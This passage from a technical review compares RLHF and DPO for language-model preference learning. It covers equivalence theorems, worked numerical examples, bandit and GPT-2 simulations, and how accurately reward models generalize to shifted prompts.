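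Nika and colleagues prove that $\pi_r$ is reachable if the reference policy belongs to the log-linear class and every reward feature is a weighted sum of policy features, so the policy can have many more features than the reward. The policy's weights must also be allowed to grow, because the optimal ones contain the reward's weights divided by $\beta$, which makes them twenty times larger at $\beta=0.05$. If the policy has more features than the reward, DPO and RLHF generally give different results on finite data, since DPO has to fit more weights from the same labels. Extra prompts still add nothing to RLHF once the existing ones determine the policy's weights, so RLHF outperforming DPO is not evidence that unlabeled prompts helped.

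The equivalence also casts doubt on Nika and colleagues' conclusion, based on the rates in the previous section, that RLHF seems better for small samples and DPO for large ones when both use equally many features. If the features are shared and no cap on the weights affects the solution, the two methods learn the same policy, and both upper bounds apply to it. Neither method can then outperform the other, and the difference in rates comes from the two analyses.

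### Swamy and colleagues' equivalence theorems

Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so they aren't log-linear in features of whole responses. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove an equivalence that doesn't need linearity. They distinguish global reward models, which read the whole response and output a score, from local ones, which sum the log-probabilities that a policy gives to the response's tokens. DPO fits a local reward model if one ignores the reference policy.

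Theorem 2.2 assumes that the global and local classes contain the same functions and that every optimization is exact. It also omits the reference policy and replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many responses. Under these assumptions, two-stage RLHF and direct maximum likelihood produce the same policy, no matter how few pairs there are or what they cover.

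Fitting the global reward and fitting the local reward both maximize the same likelihood over the same functions, so the global reward $\hat r$ equals $\log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that direct fitting finds. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus finds the member of $\Pi$ closest in KL divergence to the distribution proportional to $e^{\hat r}$. That distribution is $\hat\pi$, which belongs to $\Pi$, so reinforcement learning returns it unchanged.

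Theorem 2.3 adds the reference policy and shows that RLHF gives the same result as DPO, under the additional assumption that $\Pi$ contains the best of all possible policies both with and without the reference. This assumption is needed because the DPO solution is the solution without a reference multiplied by the reference policy, and a network that can represent each factor may be unable to represent their product.

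In both theorems, the labeled pairs can come from a handful of prompts, while the policy step averages over the whole prompt distribution. Two-stage RLHF therefore has unlimited unlabeled prompts, yet it gains nothing over direct fitting.

Swamy and colleagues support this with the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. If someone computes a reward model from a preference dataset $\mathcal D$ and then a policy from the reward model, each step can lose information about people's true preferences but can't add any:

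$$I(r^*;\hat\pi)\le I(r^*;\hat r)\le I(r^*;\mathcal D),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The reward model's scores on new responses only restate what it learned from the original labels. Swamy and colleagues add that, with a reward model in hand, one could in principle compute the optimal policy by dynamic programming without ever sampling from the policy.

The argument is correct that unlabeled prompts add no information about preferences, since scoring answers to the Brazilian question tells us nothing new about what people like. But it leaves out that the prompts contain information about what users ask and, in a large collection, how often they ask it. This information can be useful unless $\pi_r$ is reachable and the existing prompts uniquely determine it, in which case the same policy is best for any mix of questions.

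The inequality also limits only the available information, and a learning algorithm may not extract all of it. Swamy and colleagues compare this to a Sudoku with extra cells filled in. The original cells already determine the solution, but the extra ones make it easier to find.

The proofs assume that only one function fits the labels best, but a flexible network can usually fit a finite dataset in many ways that differ on prompts outside it. Swamy and colleagues note that their argument then applies to sets of solutions, so RLHF and DPO have the same set of best policies. A training run ends with one policy in or near that set, and the theorems don't guarantee that the two methods reach the same one.

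### A policy that has to compromise

If $\Pi$ doesn't contain $\pi_r$, no policy in $\Pi$ makes all the divergences in $J_q$ zero. Lowering the divergence at one prompt can raise it at another, so the best policy depends on the shares $q_x$. The smallest example of this has two prompts.

Prompt A has $x=2$, prompt B has $x=-1$, and users ask them equally often. Response 1 has reward $x$ and response 2 always has reward 0, so response 1 is better for A and worse for B. Let $\beta=1$ and let the reference policy choose each response half the time. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives response 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ on every prompt. Annotators have labeled A many times but have not labeled B.

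At A, response 1 wins $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, of the comparisons. DPO matches this by setting the implicit reward gap $\theta$ to 2. Two-stage RLHF first fits a reward model, here $r_\phi(x,1)=\phi x$ and $r_\phi(x,2)=0$. The labels at A require $2\phi=2$, so $\phi=1$. If the policy step uses only A, the best policy has $\theta=2$, the same as DPO. The reward model predicts gaps of 2 at A and $-1$ at B, so if the policy step uses both prompts equally, the best policy has $\theta=0.5$, the average of the two gaps.

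The penalized value over both prompts is the average true reward minus the KL divergence:

$$V(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\sigma(\theta)\,(2-1)-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

For $\theta=2$ this is $0.44-0.33=0.11$. For $\theta=0.5$ it is $0.31-0.03=0.28$, the highest value any $\theta$ can reach. Adding B to the training prompts more than doubles the value without any labels at B.

| Training | $\theta$ | Value if the true gap at B is $-1$ | Value if the true gap at B is $+1$ |
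|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on labeled A | 2 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| RLHF, policy step on A | 2 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| RLHF, policy step on A and B | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.90 |

The gain disappears if the policy can treat the two prompts differently. For example, if its log-odds for response 1 are $\theta x$, training on A alone gives $\theta=1$. This is also right for B, so the value is 0.53 with or without B in the training set.

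The mix of prompts matters more than their number. If A makes up a share $s$ of the policy-training prompts, the policy step gives $\theta=3s-1$. A pool with 20% A and 80% B gives $\theta=-0.4$ and a value of 0.18 on the even mix that users send. A pool with only B gives a value of 0.02, which is worse than training on A alone. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would not change these values.

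With labels at B, DPO would do almost as well as RLHF. DPO on plentiful labels from both prompts averages the win rates, 88% and 27%, to 57%, which gives $\theta=0.30$ and a value of 0.276, compared with 0.281 for RLHF. So nearly all of the gain in the example comes from including B rather than from switching methods, and the reward model makes it possible to include B without labels.

That contribution depends on the reward model extrapolating correctly from A to B. Labels at A are consistent with both a reward of $x$ and a reward of $|x|$. If the true reward is $|x|$, response 1 is better at B by 1, but the reward model still predicts $-1$ there, so the policy step still gives $\theta=0.5$. This policy now has a value of 0.90, while the policy trained on A alone has 0.99, so the ranking of the two reverses.

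However, including B can help even when the reward model is wrong about it. Training on A alone gives the policy that would be best if the gap at B were also 2, so the choice is between predicting $-1$ and implicitly predicting 2. Including B gives a better policy whenever the true gap there is below about 0.30. If the two responses at B are equally good, the reward model is off by 1, but including B still gives 0.59, compared with 0.55 for training on A alone. Unlabeled prompts help when the reward model's error on them does less harm than the error the policy would make by carrying over its behavior from the labeled prompts.

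### Which class is too weak

In the example, the reward model can distinguish A from B and the policy can't. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, by Ruizhe Shi, Minhak Song and colleagues, analyzes other combinations of reward model and policy. It assumes unlimited labeled comparisons and exact optimization, and measures a policy by its penalized value under the true reward $r^*$. The best policy by that measure is $\pi^*$.

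| Proposition | Reward class contains $r^*$ | Policy class contains $\pi^*$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach $\pi^*$ |
| 3 | Yes | No | RLHF reaches the best policy in the class, and DPO can fall short |
| 5 | No | Yes | DPO reaches $\pi^*$, and RLHF can fall short |
| 6 | No | No, and the two classes match | RLHF and DPO are equal |

An example with one prompt and three responses shows that the gaps in Propositions 3 and 5 can be strict. Responses $a_1$ and $a_2$ have reward $r$, $a_3$ has reward 0, and the reference policy is uniform. The feature vector of $a_3$ is the midpoint of those of $a_1$ and $a_2$.

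To get Proposition 3, let the policy be log-linear in these features. The log-probability of $a_3$ then always lies halfway between those of the good responses, so the policy can make $a_3$ rare only by making one of the good responses even rarer. DPO fits the policy to the comparisons. People choose $a_1$ over $a_2$ half the time, and favoring either one fits the comparisons with $a_3$ worse overall. DPO therefore returns the uniform policy and gives the bad response a third of the time, however large $r$ is. In RLHF, the learned rewards of $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both $r$, so the policy can give one of them almost always and the other almost never. With $\beta=1$ and $r=6$, RLHF's value is about 4.90, against 4.00 for DPO. Favoring one good response raises the expected reward by more than the KL penalty only when $r$ exceeds $3\beta$. Below that, RLHF also returns the uniform policy.

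Proposition 5 instead allows any policy but requires the reward model to be linear in the features, so the model has to score $a_3$ as the average of $a_1$ and $a_2$. The reward model that best fits the comparisons gives all three responses the same score. The policy step then has nothing to optimize and returns the reference policy, with a value of 4.00 at $r=6$. DPO fits the comparisons directly and reaches the optimum of 5.60. Shi and colleagues mention InstructGPT as a possible real case of a weak reward class, because it paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a policy of up to 175 billion parameters.

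When both classes are inadequate and don't match, either method can win. The paper constructs examples in both directions.

Proposition 6 resembles Swamy and colleagues' Theorem 2.3 but doesn't assume that the best policies are reachable. That assumption is unnecessary because the proposition compares the reward class with the implicit rewards, which already contain the reference policy. Both methods then fit the same functions to the same labels and get the same reward. DPO's policy is optimal for that reward and lies in $\Pi$, so the policy step can't improve on it at any prompt.

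The same holds in the two-prompt example. If the reward model, like the policy, had to give every prompt the same gap, it would predict a gap of 2 at B, and RLHF on A and B would return $\theta=2$ and a value of 0.11. So unlabeled prompts are useful only if the reward model can represent a difference between prompts that the policy can't.

None of the four propositions varies the set of prompts. Both methods train on comparisons from the same distribution that is later used to evaluate them, so Proposition 3 describes an advantage RLHF has even when there are no unlabeled prompts. The simulations in the next section test some of the propositions, but the two-prompt example more directly addresses what unlabeled prompts contribute.

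It is hard to say how often a language model is in the situation Proposition 3 describes. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to miss its target than a reward model of the same size because its target is harder to learn. The reward model only has to score a finished response, while the policy has to assign a probability to every next token, and the right probability depends on the reward of every possible continuation. This argument is about relative difficulty, so it doesn't establish that a fully trained model with billions of parameters has to do worse on some prompts to do better on others.

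### Simple rewards and complicated policies

The harder target also matters when the policy class is large enough, and Swamy and colleagues base their explanation of RLHF's success on this. Many problems have a generation-verification gap, meaning that checking an answer is easier than producing one. A reward model for the South African question could check whether the finished answer contains the right name, while a policy has to choose "The", then "current", and so on, so that the sentence ends up containing that name.

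In their setting without a reference policy and with $\beta=1$, the policy's log-probabilities at each step correspond, up to a constant, to

$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{\text{completions of }(s,a)}e^{r(\text{completion})},$$

where $s$ is the text so far and $a$ the next token. Fitting a policy directly means fitting $Q$, which mixes the reward with everything that could follow. One can go back and forth between a policy and its $Q$ by taking logarithms and exponentials, but going from a reward to either of them requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. DPO avoids that computation and has to learn the result of it from labels.

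Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a maze. A model can learn the reward just from seeing that people prefer routes that reach the goal without passing through walls over all others. To learn a policy directly, it needs comparisons that show which direction is best in every cell.

Swamy and colleagues hypothesize that reward training finds a relatively simple reward, because large networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions from fewer samples. The policy step then finds the optimal policy for that reward, so the two stages together search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches all of $\Pi$. By Theorem 3.1, if the policy step is exact and the relevant solutions are reachable, RLHF gives the maximum-likelihood policy among those optimal for some reward in $\mathcal R_{\text{sim}}$, the set of simple rewards.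 This is compatible with the data-processing inequality, because the advantage comes from ruling out candidates and requires no new information. An offline method restricted to the same candidates would do equally well, but they know of no way to impose the restriction except by training a reward model and optimizing it.

They acknowledge a weak point in the hypothesis. Reward models are often the same size as the policy, so counting the functions each can represent predicts no difference. The hypothesis therefore depends entirely on the tendency of training to prefer simple functions, which has several competing explanations. It can still be tested, because it implies that the advantage over direct fitting should vanish when a response is a single token, since the policy then follows directly from the reward, and when labels are plentiful enough to determine the policy everywhere.

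Shi and colleagues prove that a reward model can be more accurate than DPO in a task where a response has two tokens and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. The reward model's squared error can be of order $k\log d/n$. DPO's is at least of order $d/n$, because its weights for the first token must also account for the value of the second, which spreads them over all the features. The paper cites a finding that 4.2% to 7.5% of the features can be enough for an effective reward model. With $d=4{,}096$, that makes $k\log d$ between about 1,430 and 2,550, so the reward model's error would be 1.6 to 2.9 times smaller than DPO's, ignoring constants. However, the lower bound for DPO requires $n$ of order $d^2$, about 17 million pairs here, and the reward model's better rate requires an estimator that limits the number of nonzero weights. Another estimator takes less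 computation, but its guarantee, $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, is worse than $d/n$ at those sample sizes, so it doesn't show an advantage over DPO. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither estimator. The theorem supports the idea that an explicit reward can be more accurate than DPO's implicit one, but it can't show by how much for a real model.

Under this account, the policy step compares the policy with $\pi_r$ only at the prompts it trains on, and a flexible network can drift from $\pi_r$ elsewhere. Each unlabeled prompt adds a point where the simple reward constrains the policy. The number of labels needed then depends on how complicated the reward is, and the number of prompts needed depends on how complicated the policy is.

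*Beyond RLHF* (2025) derives bounds that have this form. It assumes that people's choices follow the probabilities of an ideal language model $\pi^*$, raised to a power $\gamma$, and measures the KL divergence between $\pi^*$ and the trained policy. With finite classes of $|\Pi|$ policies and $|\mathcal R|$ rewards, and ignoring constants and the confidence level, the bounds are

$$\underbrace{\frac{C_\Pi}{\gamma^2}\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}_{\text{direct fitting}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}+\frac{C_{\mathcal R}}{\gamma^2}\,\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{n}}_{\text{reward model, then policy step}}.$$

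The method on the right is RLHF with an added entropy bonus. The coefficients $C_\Pi$ and $C_{\mathcal R}$ are large when the labeled responses rarely resemble those $\pi^*$ would give. Direct fitting multiplies the complexity of the whole policy class by such a coefficient, while the two-stage method multiplies only the complexity of the reward class, because the policy generates its own responses in the second stage.

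The term $\log|\Pi|/n$ comes from the policy step, which uses the prompts in the dataset but not their labels. The paper proves the bound only for a policy step on the labeled prompts. If the step used $m$ independent unlabeled prompts, this term should become $\log|\Pi|/m$.

Suppose $\log|\Pi|=10{,}000$, $\log|\mathcal R|=100$, both coefficients are 10, $\gamma=1$ and $n=20{,}000$. The bound is 5 for direct fitting and 0.55 for the two-stage method, of which 0.50 comes from the policy step. Ten times as many prompts would reduce the two-stage bound to 0.10. If the reward class were as large as the policy class, the two-stage bound would be 5.5, and the same extra prompts would only reduce it to 5.05. As in Li and colleagues' bound, unlabeled prompts help most when the reward error is smaller than the policy error, which here means that the reward is much easier to learn than the policy.

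In these bounds, unlike in the two-prompt example, the policy class contains $\pi^*$ and every policy that a reward in $\mathcal R$ implies. Extra prompts help because a limited number of prompts can't single out the right policy. How many prompts a language model needs for that has to be measured. In Swamy and colleagues' own summarization experiments, nearly tripling the training data with unlabeled prompts barely improved the policy.

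## Simulations where the true reward is known

Nobody has a formula for what people want from a chatbot, so experiments on real language models need more human judges or another model to grade the results. In a simulation, the experimenter writes the reward function, draws labels from it, hides it from the training methods, and computes how far each trained policy falls short. Li and colleagues did this with two small bandit problems, and *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* did something similar with a small language model.

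### A linear bandit with 20 labeled pairs

In the first bandit problem, a prompt is a number $x$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and there are four possible responses, which we can number 1 to 4. The true reward is

$$r^*(x,y)=y\cos(\pi x)+\frac{2}{y}\sin(\pi x).$$

The true reward is a weighted sum of two features, $y\cos(\pi x)$ and $\sin(\pi x)/y$, with weights 1 and 2. Response 4 is best when $x$ is below about 0.35, and response 1 is best above that. The average reward is 1.86 for the best policy and 0.66 for choosing responses at random.

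Li and colleagues collected 20 labeled pairs of randomly picked responses. They fitted a reward model that uses the same two features as the true reward, so only the noise in the 20 labels can keep it from finding the right weights. They then trained one policy with DPO on the 20 pairs, one against the reward model on the 20 labeled prompts (RMB-PO), and one against the reward model on 200 unlabeled prompts (RMB-PO+). The reference policy chooses at random, and $\beta$ is 0.01.

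Each policy is log-linear in two features. In one version of the experiment, these are the reward model's features. In the other, sine and cosine swap places, so the policy sees $y\sin(\pi x)$ and $\cos(\pi x)/y$ instead. The measure is the optimality gap, the difference in average true reward between the best policy and the trained one, estimated on 5,000 prompts. Li and colleagues ran ten random seeds, dropped the best and the worst, and averaged the rest. They also varied the number of unlabeled prompts, and repeated the comparison on a second problem with neural networks. These are the optimality gaps, where smaller is better:

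| Problem | DPO | Policy step on $n$ labeled prompts | $m=2n$ unlabeled | $m=5n$ unlabeled | $m=10n$ unlabeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, shared features ($n=20$) | 0.0865 | 0.0688 | 0.0651 | 0.0647 | 0.0652 |
| Linear, different features ($n=20$) | 0.4871 | 0.2828 | 0.2676 | 0.2653 | 0.2685 |
| Neural ($n=50$) | 0.4353 | 0.3230 | 0.1967 | 0.1923 | 0.1855 |

In both linear versions, most of the improvement over DPO comes from running the policy step on the same 20 prompts. Moving to 200 unlabeled prompts accounts for 17% of the total improvement with shared features and 7% with different features. With different features, the gaps at 40, 100 and 200 prompts vary by 0.003 in no consistent order, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

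In the version with different features, the policy class is too weak. Even the best-tuned near-deterministic policy with the swapped features moves from response 4 to response 1 through 3 and 2, which are never the right answer. This leaves a gap of about 0.08 even with a perfect reward model and unlimited prompts. Li and colleagues plotted the learned policies for this version and found that DPO follows the best policy well near the labeled prompts, while the policies trained against the reward model tend to do better between them, as one would expect if the reward model generalizes better than the policy.

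The reported gaps are still three to six times that 0.08, and reward error doesn't seem large enough to account for the rest. With shared features, all the errors together reduced performance by only 0.065 when the policy trained on unlabeled prompts. The shared-feature results have a problem of their own, which may explain both.

### Why is there any gap with shared features?

The earlier equivalence result for log-linear policies implies that the three methods should return the same policy here, as long as the policy-training prompts determine its two weights. One prompt is enough, except at a few values of $x$ where one feature is zero, because its four responses give three independent log-odds for the two unknowns. The three gaps should therefore be equal, but Li and colleagues report 0.0865, 0.0688 and 0.0652.

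Separable data can't be the explanation here. If some choice of weights ranked all 20 labeled pairs correctly, scaling those weights up would always fit the labels better, so the likelihood would have no maximum. Each method's result would then depend on its solver and on when it stopped. But a reward model fitted to separable data would rank every training pair correctly, and Li and colleagues report a training accuracy of only 60% to 80%. Noisy labels should give about that accuracy, since even the true reward would agree with only about 74% of labels drawn from it.

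Dropping the best and worst seeds can't be it either, since identical policies have identical gaps on every seed.

Incomplete optimization is much more plausible. Li and colleagues fitted the reward model with a convex solver, which finds the exact optimum, but trained the policies with AdaGrad. AdaGrad divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of that weight's past squared gradients, so steps get shorter over time. With their step size of 0.1, a weight can move by at most about $0.2\sqrt{T}$ in $T$ steps, as long as the gradient doesn't grow. The optimal policy weights are the reward weights divided by $\beta=0.01$, which makes them 100 times larger. If the reward model had found the true weights 1 and 2, the policy would have to reach 100 and 200. Starting near zero, the second weight would need about a million steps. The paper doesn't give the number of steps.

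Stopping early should also hurt DPO more than the other two methods, which matches the order of the results. DPO multiplies the policy's weights by $\beta$ before comparing them with the labels. When the weights are around 5, the implicit rewards are still close to zero, so the gradient is nearly constant and AdaGrad changes both weights at the same rate. An interrupted DPO run therefore ends with two weights of similar size, even if the labels imply that one should be twice the other. If the signs are right, this puts the switch from response 4 to response 1 at $x=0.42$ instead of 0.35 and lowers the reward by about 0.025. If training on 20 noisy labels gives one weight the wrong sign, the reward falls much further.

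The policy step needs less precise weights, because it maximizes expected reward and a policy can collect nearly all of that before its weights reach their final values. With weights of 10 and 20, a tenth of the target, the gap is only about 0.002. The result still depends slightly on the prompts. With 20 prompts, the switch can sit almost anywhere between two neighboring prompts without changing the training objective much, and only the last, slow part of the optimization would put it in the right place. With more prompts, the optimization locates the switch sooner. A switch that is off by 0.05 adds about 0.013 to the gap, so a gain of 0.0036 from extra prompts is the right order of magnitude.

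The same explanation would fit the large gaps with different features, where the best policy needs one weight about 28 times as large as the other. Equal weights give a gap of about 0.40 in that setting, not far from DPO's 0.49.

All this is an unconfirmed inference from the formulas. It is easy to test because Li, Xu and Yu's code repository for the paper, *policy optimization*, has one script for each bandit. Someone could run the linear one for much longer and see whether the three gaps merge.

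Li and colleagues conclude from the shared-feature result that training on out-of-preference data is crucial even when the policy and the reward model share good features. But the result may show only that extra prompts help an optimizer that stops early, not that the converged policy needs them. That weaker claim could still matter in practice, since nobody trains a language model to convergence either.

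### A neural bandit with 50 labeled pairs

In the second problem, the methods need not agree. A prompt is a list of 50 numbers, each drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1, and there are ten possible responses. The true reward is a fixed neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The reward model and the policy are separate networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, while the policy takes only a prompt and returns a probability for each response. Li and colleagues used 50 labeled pairs and trained everything with Adam, a standard optimizer, with a step size of 0.001.

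In this setting, unlabeled prompts account for more than half of the total improvement over DPO. Running the policy step on the 50 labeled prompts leaves a gap of 0.323, and running it on 100 unlabeled prompts instead cuts the gap by 39%, to 0.197. The policy network has about 8,000 weights, so 50 prompts barely constrain its behavior on other prompts.

Going from 100 to 500 prompts lowered the gap by only another 0.011. Li and colleagues' error bound predicts a floor, but the curve flattens too early for a $1/\sqrt m$ rate. If the prompt-sampling error fell at that rate, this step would have lowered the gap by about a third more than the step from 50 to 100 did, but it lowered it by less than a tenth as much.

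So the first step probably changes more than the number of prompts. The policy step on 50 prompts reuses the prompts the reward model was fitted to, while the runs with unlabeled prompts use fresh ones. A network this size can memorize 50 labels, including the wrong ones, and a policy trained on the same prompts would copy those mistakes. On fresh prompts, the reward model has no memorized labels to pass on. A policy step on 50 fresh prompts would separate the two effects, but Li and colleagues didn't include one.

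The reward model may also be simple enough for the policy to learn quickly. Each of the ten responses appears in only about ten of the 50 pairs, so the reward model may learn little more than which responses are good on average. A policy wouldn't need many prompts to copy that. With more labels, the reward model could pick up finer differences between prompts, and the useful number of unlabeled prompts might grow. Li and colleagues kept the number of labeled pairs fixed in each problem, so they didn't test this.

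The neural bandit shows that a reward model fitted to a few labels can improve a policy by scoring unlabeled prompts, with the labels, the reward model's design and $\beta$ all held fixed. It can't show how large the effect is for a language model, where it could be larger or smaller. The bandit's policy networks start with no knowledge, while a pretrained language model already treats similar questions similarly, so training on one prompt carries over more to similar ones. That should make extra prompts less valuable. But a pretrained reward model should also generalize much better from its labels than a small network trained from scratch, which should make extra prompts more valuable.

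The simulations also make the reward model's task easier by drawing labeled, unlabeled and test prompts from the same uniform distribution, so it never has to score a kind of prompt that it has no labels for.

### GPT-2 with an oracle reward

Shi and colleagues tried the idea on a real but small language model, GPT-2-large (774 million parameters). They fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset on the safety and quality of chatbot answers. As the true reward, they used an existing GPT-2-large reward model for harmlessness, which they call the oracle. The oracle can score any response, so the experimenters know exactly what the policy is supposed to maximize, though the oracle's scores aren't the same as what people actually want.

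They then paired each of two reward models with each of two policies to test their propositions about model classes that are too weak. The strong reward model is the oracle itself. The weak one is the fine-tuned model with a new output layer, and only that layer and the last block of the network are trained, on the dataset's "safer" preferences. The strong policy trains all of its parameters, while the weak policy keeps the first half of its blocks frozen.

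Both methods in this test generate fresh responses to the same 10,000 prompts. The DPO variant is online DPO, which samples pairs from the current policy and weights each pair by the oracle's win probabilities. Instead of PPO, Shi and colleagues ran the RLHF policy step as a regression. For each sampled pair, it pushes the gap in implicit reward toward the gap in the reward model's scores:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)-\big(\hat r_\theta(y_1)-\hat r_\theta(y_2)\big)\Big]^2,$$

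with the sampling distribution held fixed when computing the gradient. This gradient points the same way as the gradient of the usual penalized objective, so the substitution is sound, and Shi and colleagues chose it because it trains more stably than PPO.

| Reward model | Policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Fully trained | RLHF, increasingly so as the reward scale grows |
| Oracle | First half frozen | RLHF |
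| Weak | Fully trained | Online DPO |
| Weak | First half frozen | Online DPO |

Each result comes from three seeds. In theory, both methods in the first row have the same optimum, but they reach it differently. Shi and colleagues multiplied the reward by 0.4, 1 and 4. Multiplying by 4 turns a reward gap of 2 into 8 and raises the win probability from 88% to 99.97%. Online DPO learns from win probabilities, which are nearly the same for gaps of 6 and 8. The regression uses the gaps themselves, so it doesn't lose this information.

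The second and third rows agree with Propositions 3 and 5, in which the method with the adequate model class wins. The theory leaves the fourth row open unless the two model classes match. Shi and colleagues attribute RLHF's worse performance to a reward model weaker than the policy.

The comparison in the last two rows is less fair than the table suggests. Online DPO uses the oracle's judgment of every fresh pair, while RLHF uses only a weak reward model's scores. In practice nobody has an oracle, so online DPO needs people or a reward model to judge the new responses. The weak reward model also seems to have been trained on the dataset's own labels, not the oracle's. If so, it differs from the oracle partly because of those labels, and not only because most of its layers were frozen. The rows do show that a policy step is no better than the scores it optimizes. Shi and colleagues interpret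 DPO's win over PPO in the original DPO paper the same way, because the reward model there started from GPT-2-large and trained for only three epochs.

Both methods used the same prompts throughout, so none of the four comparisons measures what unlabeled prompts add. The second row is the most promising setting for measuring this, because the reward is perfect and the policy is limited, as in the two-prompt example, where the right compromise depended on which prompts the policy step included. Training that half-frozen policy against the oracle on 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 prompts would show how much the number of prompts matters when the reward has no error. Repeating the experiment with the weak reward model would show whether more prompts help or just give the policy more chances to learn the reward model's mistakes.

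## Tests of reward-model accuracy on unseen prompts

Unlike the bandit simulations, real chat logs contain many kinds of prompt that the reward model has no labels for. Its scores on these prompts help the policy only if they are mostly right, so researchers test reward models on labeled pairs that were not in the training data.

### What pairwise accuracy measures

The usual test takes $N$ labeled pairs that the reward model didn't train on and counts how often the preferred response gets the higher score:

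$$\text{accuracy}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[r(x_i,y_{w,i})>r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big].$$

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on preference pairs, and even a perfect model falls short of 100% because annotators often disagree. Held-out pairs use prompts from the same dataset as the training pairs, while shifted pairs use prompts from elsewhere, which are more like a pool of unlabeled prompts.

The same test works for DPO, using the implicit reward of both responses. This test is also the right comparison for unlabeled prompts, because when the implicit reward ranks the responses wrongly, DPO has shifted probability from the better one to the worse one.

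Accuracy is averaged over a fixed set of responses, but the policy step changes how often each response appears. Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's responses are of a bad type that the reward model wrongly scores at 5, and that it correctly scores all other responses at 0. About 2% of random pairs contain exactly one bad response, so these mistakes lower accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. But the best policy for this reward multiplies the probability of the bad type by $e^{5/\beta}$ before normalizing. With $\beta=1$, it gives bad responses 60% of the time.

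Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the score gaps, which the policy step depends on. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly but exaggerates the gaps still pushes the policy too far from the reference.

### Explicit and implicit rewards under five shifts

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit reward models with DPO's implicit reward on the same training pairs. They started from three instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, and tested five kinds of shift:

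| Training pairs | Shifted test pairs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general instructions) | Five other datasets | Prompts and responses |
| Arena (chatbot conversations) | Five other datasets | Prompts and responses |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's preference data) | Five other datasets | Prompts and responses |
| UltraFeedback | New responses from two versions of LLaMA-3-8B | Responses |
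| Summaries of Reddit posts | Summaries of CNN and DailyMail articles | Prompts |

In the first three settings, the annotator sometimes changes too. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback and Nectar, while people labeled the other datasets. Some errors in these settings may reflect a difference in taste between GPT-4 and human annotators.

These are the accuracies in the first three settings, in percent, averaged over three seeds:

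| Model | Training pairs | Explicit, held-out | Implicit, held-out | Explicit, shifted | Implicit, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
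| Mistral-7B | Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 66.4 |

On held-out pairs, the two kinds of reward are about equally accurate, averaging 76.6% and 76.7%. On shifted pairs, the explicit reward model is more accurate in every row, by 1 to 5 points. Lin and colleagues report that using the implicit reward lowers accuracy by 3 points on average and by 7 at most. In their individual comparisons, the explicit model was ahead in 52.4% of the held-out ones and 95.2% of the shifted ones. It also did better in the two controlled settings, where only the responses or only the prompts change.

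Explicit reward models transfer better than implicit ones, but the difference is small compared with the accuracy both lose. When the test data change, the accuracy of explicit models drops by about 10 points on average, and they rank only two pairs in three correctly. The accuracy of implicit rewards drops by about 13 points.

Not all of that loss comes from unfamiliar prompts, since some datasets are harder. Lin and colleagues' results for Gemma-2B on single test sets help separate the two causes. An explicit model trained on UltraFeedback scores 74.4% on Arena, and one trained on Arena scores 74.1%, so the shift doesn't reduce accuracy here. UltraFeedback has about 340,000 pairs with prompts from many sources, while Arena has 22,000 pairs. On HH-RLHF, the model trained on UltraFeedback scores 58.0%, but one trained on HH-RLHF scores 70.4%. A reward model's accuracy on new prompts therefore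 depends heavily on its training pairs.

The implicit reward is sometimes more accurate than the explicit model. With Gemma-2B trained on Arena, it is about a point better on both UltraFeedback and Nectar. It also scores higher on RewardBench, a benchmark with separate sets for chat, safety and reasoning, with 60.1% against 56.3%. Arena is the smallest of the three training sets, so these results are some evidence against the idea that explicit models always need fewer labels.

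### Fewer labels

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* compares the two kinds of reward at different numbers of labels. Shi and colleagues used the same fine-tuned GPT-2-large as in their oracle experiments and took preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, labeled separately for the better answer and the safer one. For each kind of label, they trained with DPO and with an explicit reward model on subsets of 1,000 to 9,000 pairs. The explicit model was more accurate on both kinds of label, and its advantage appeared as the number of pairs fell.

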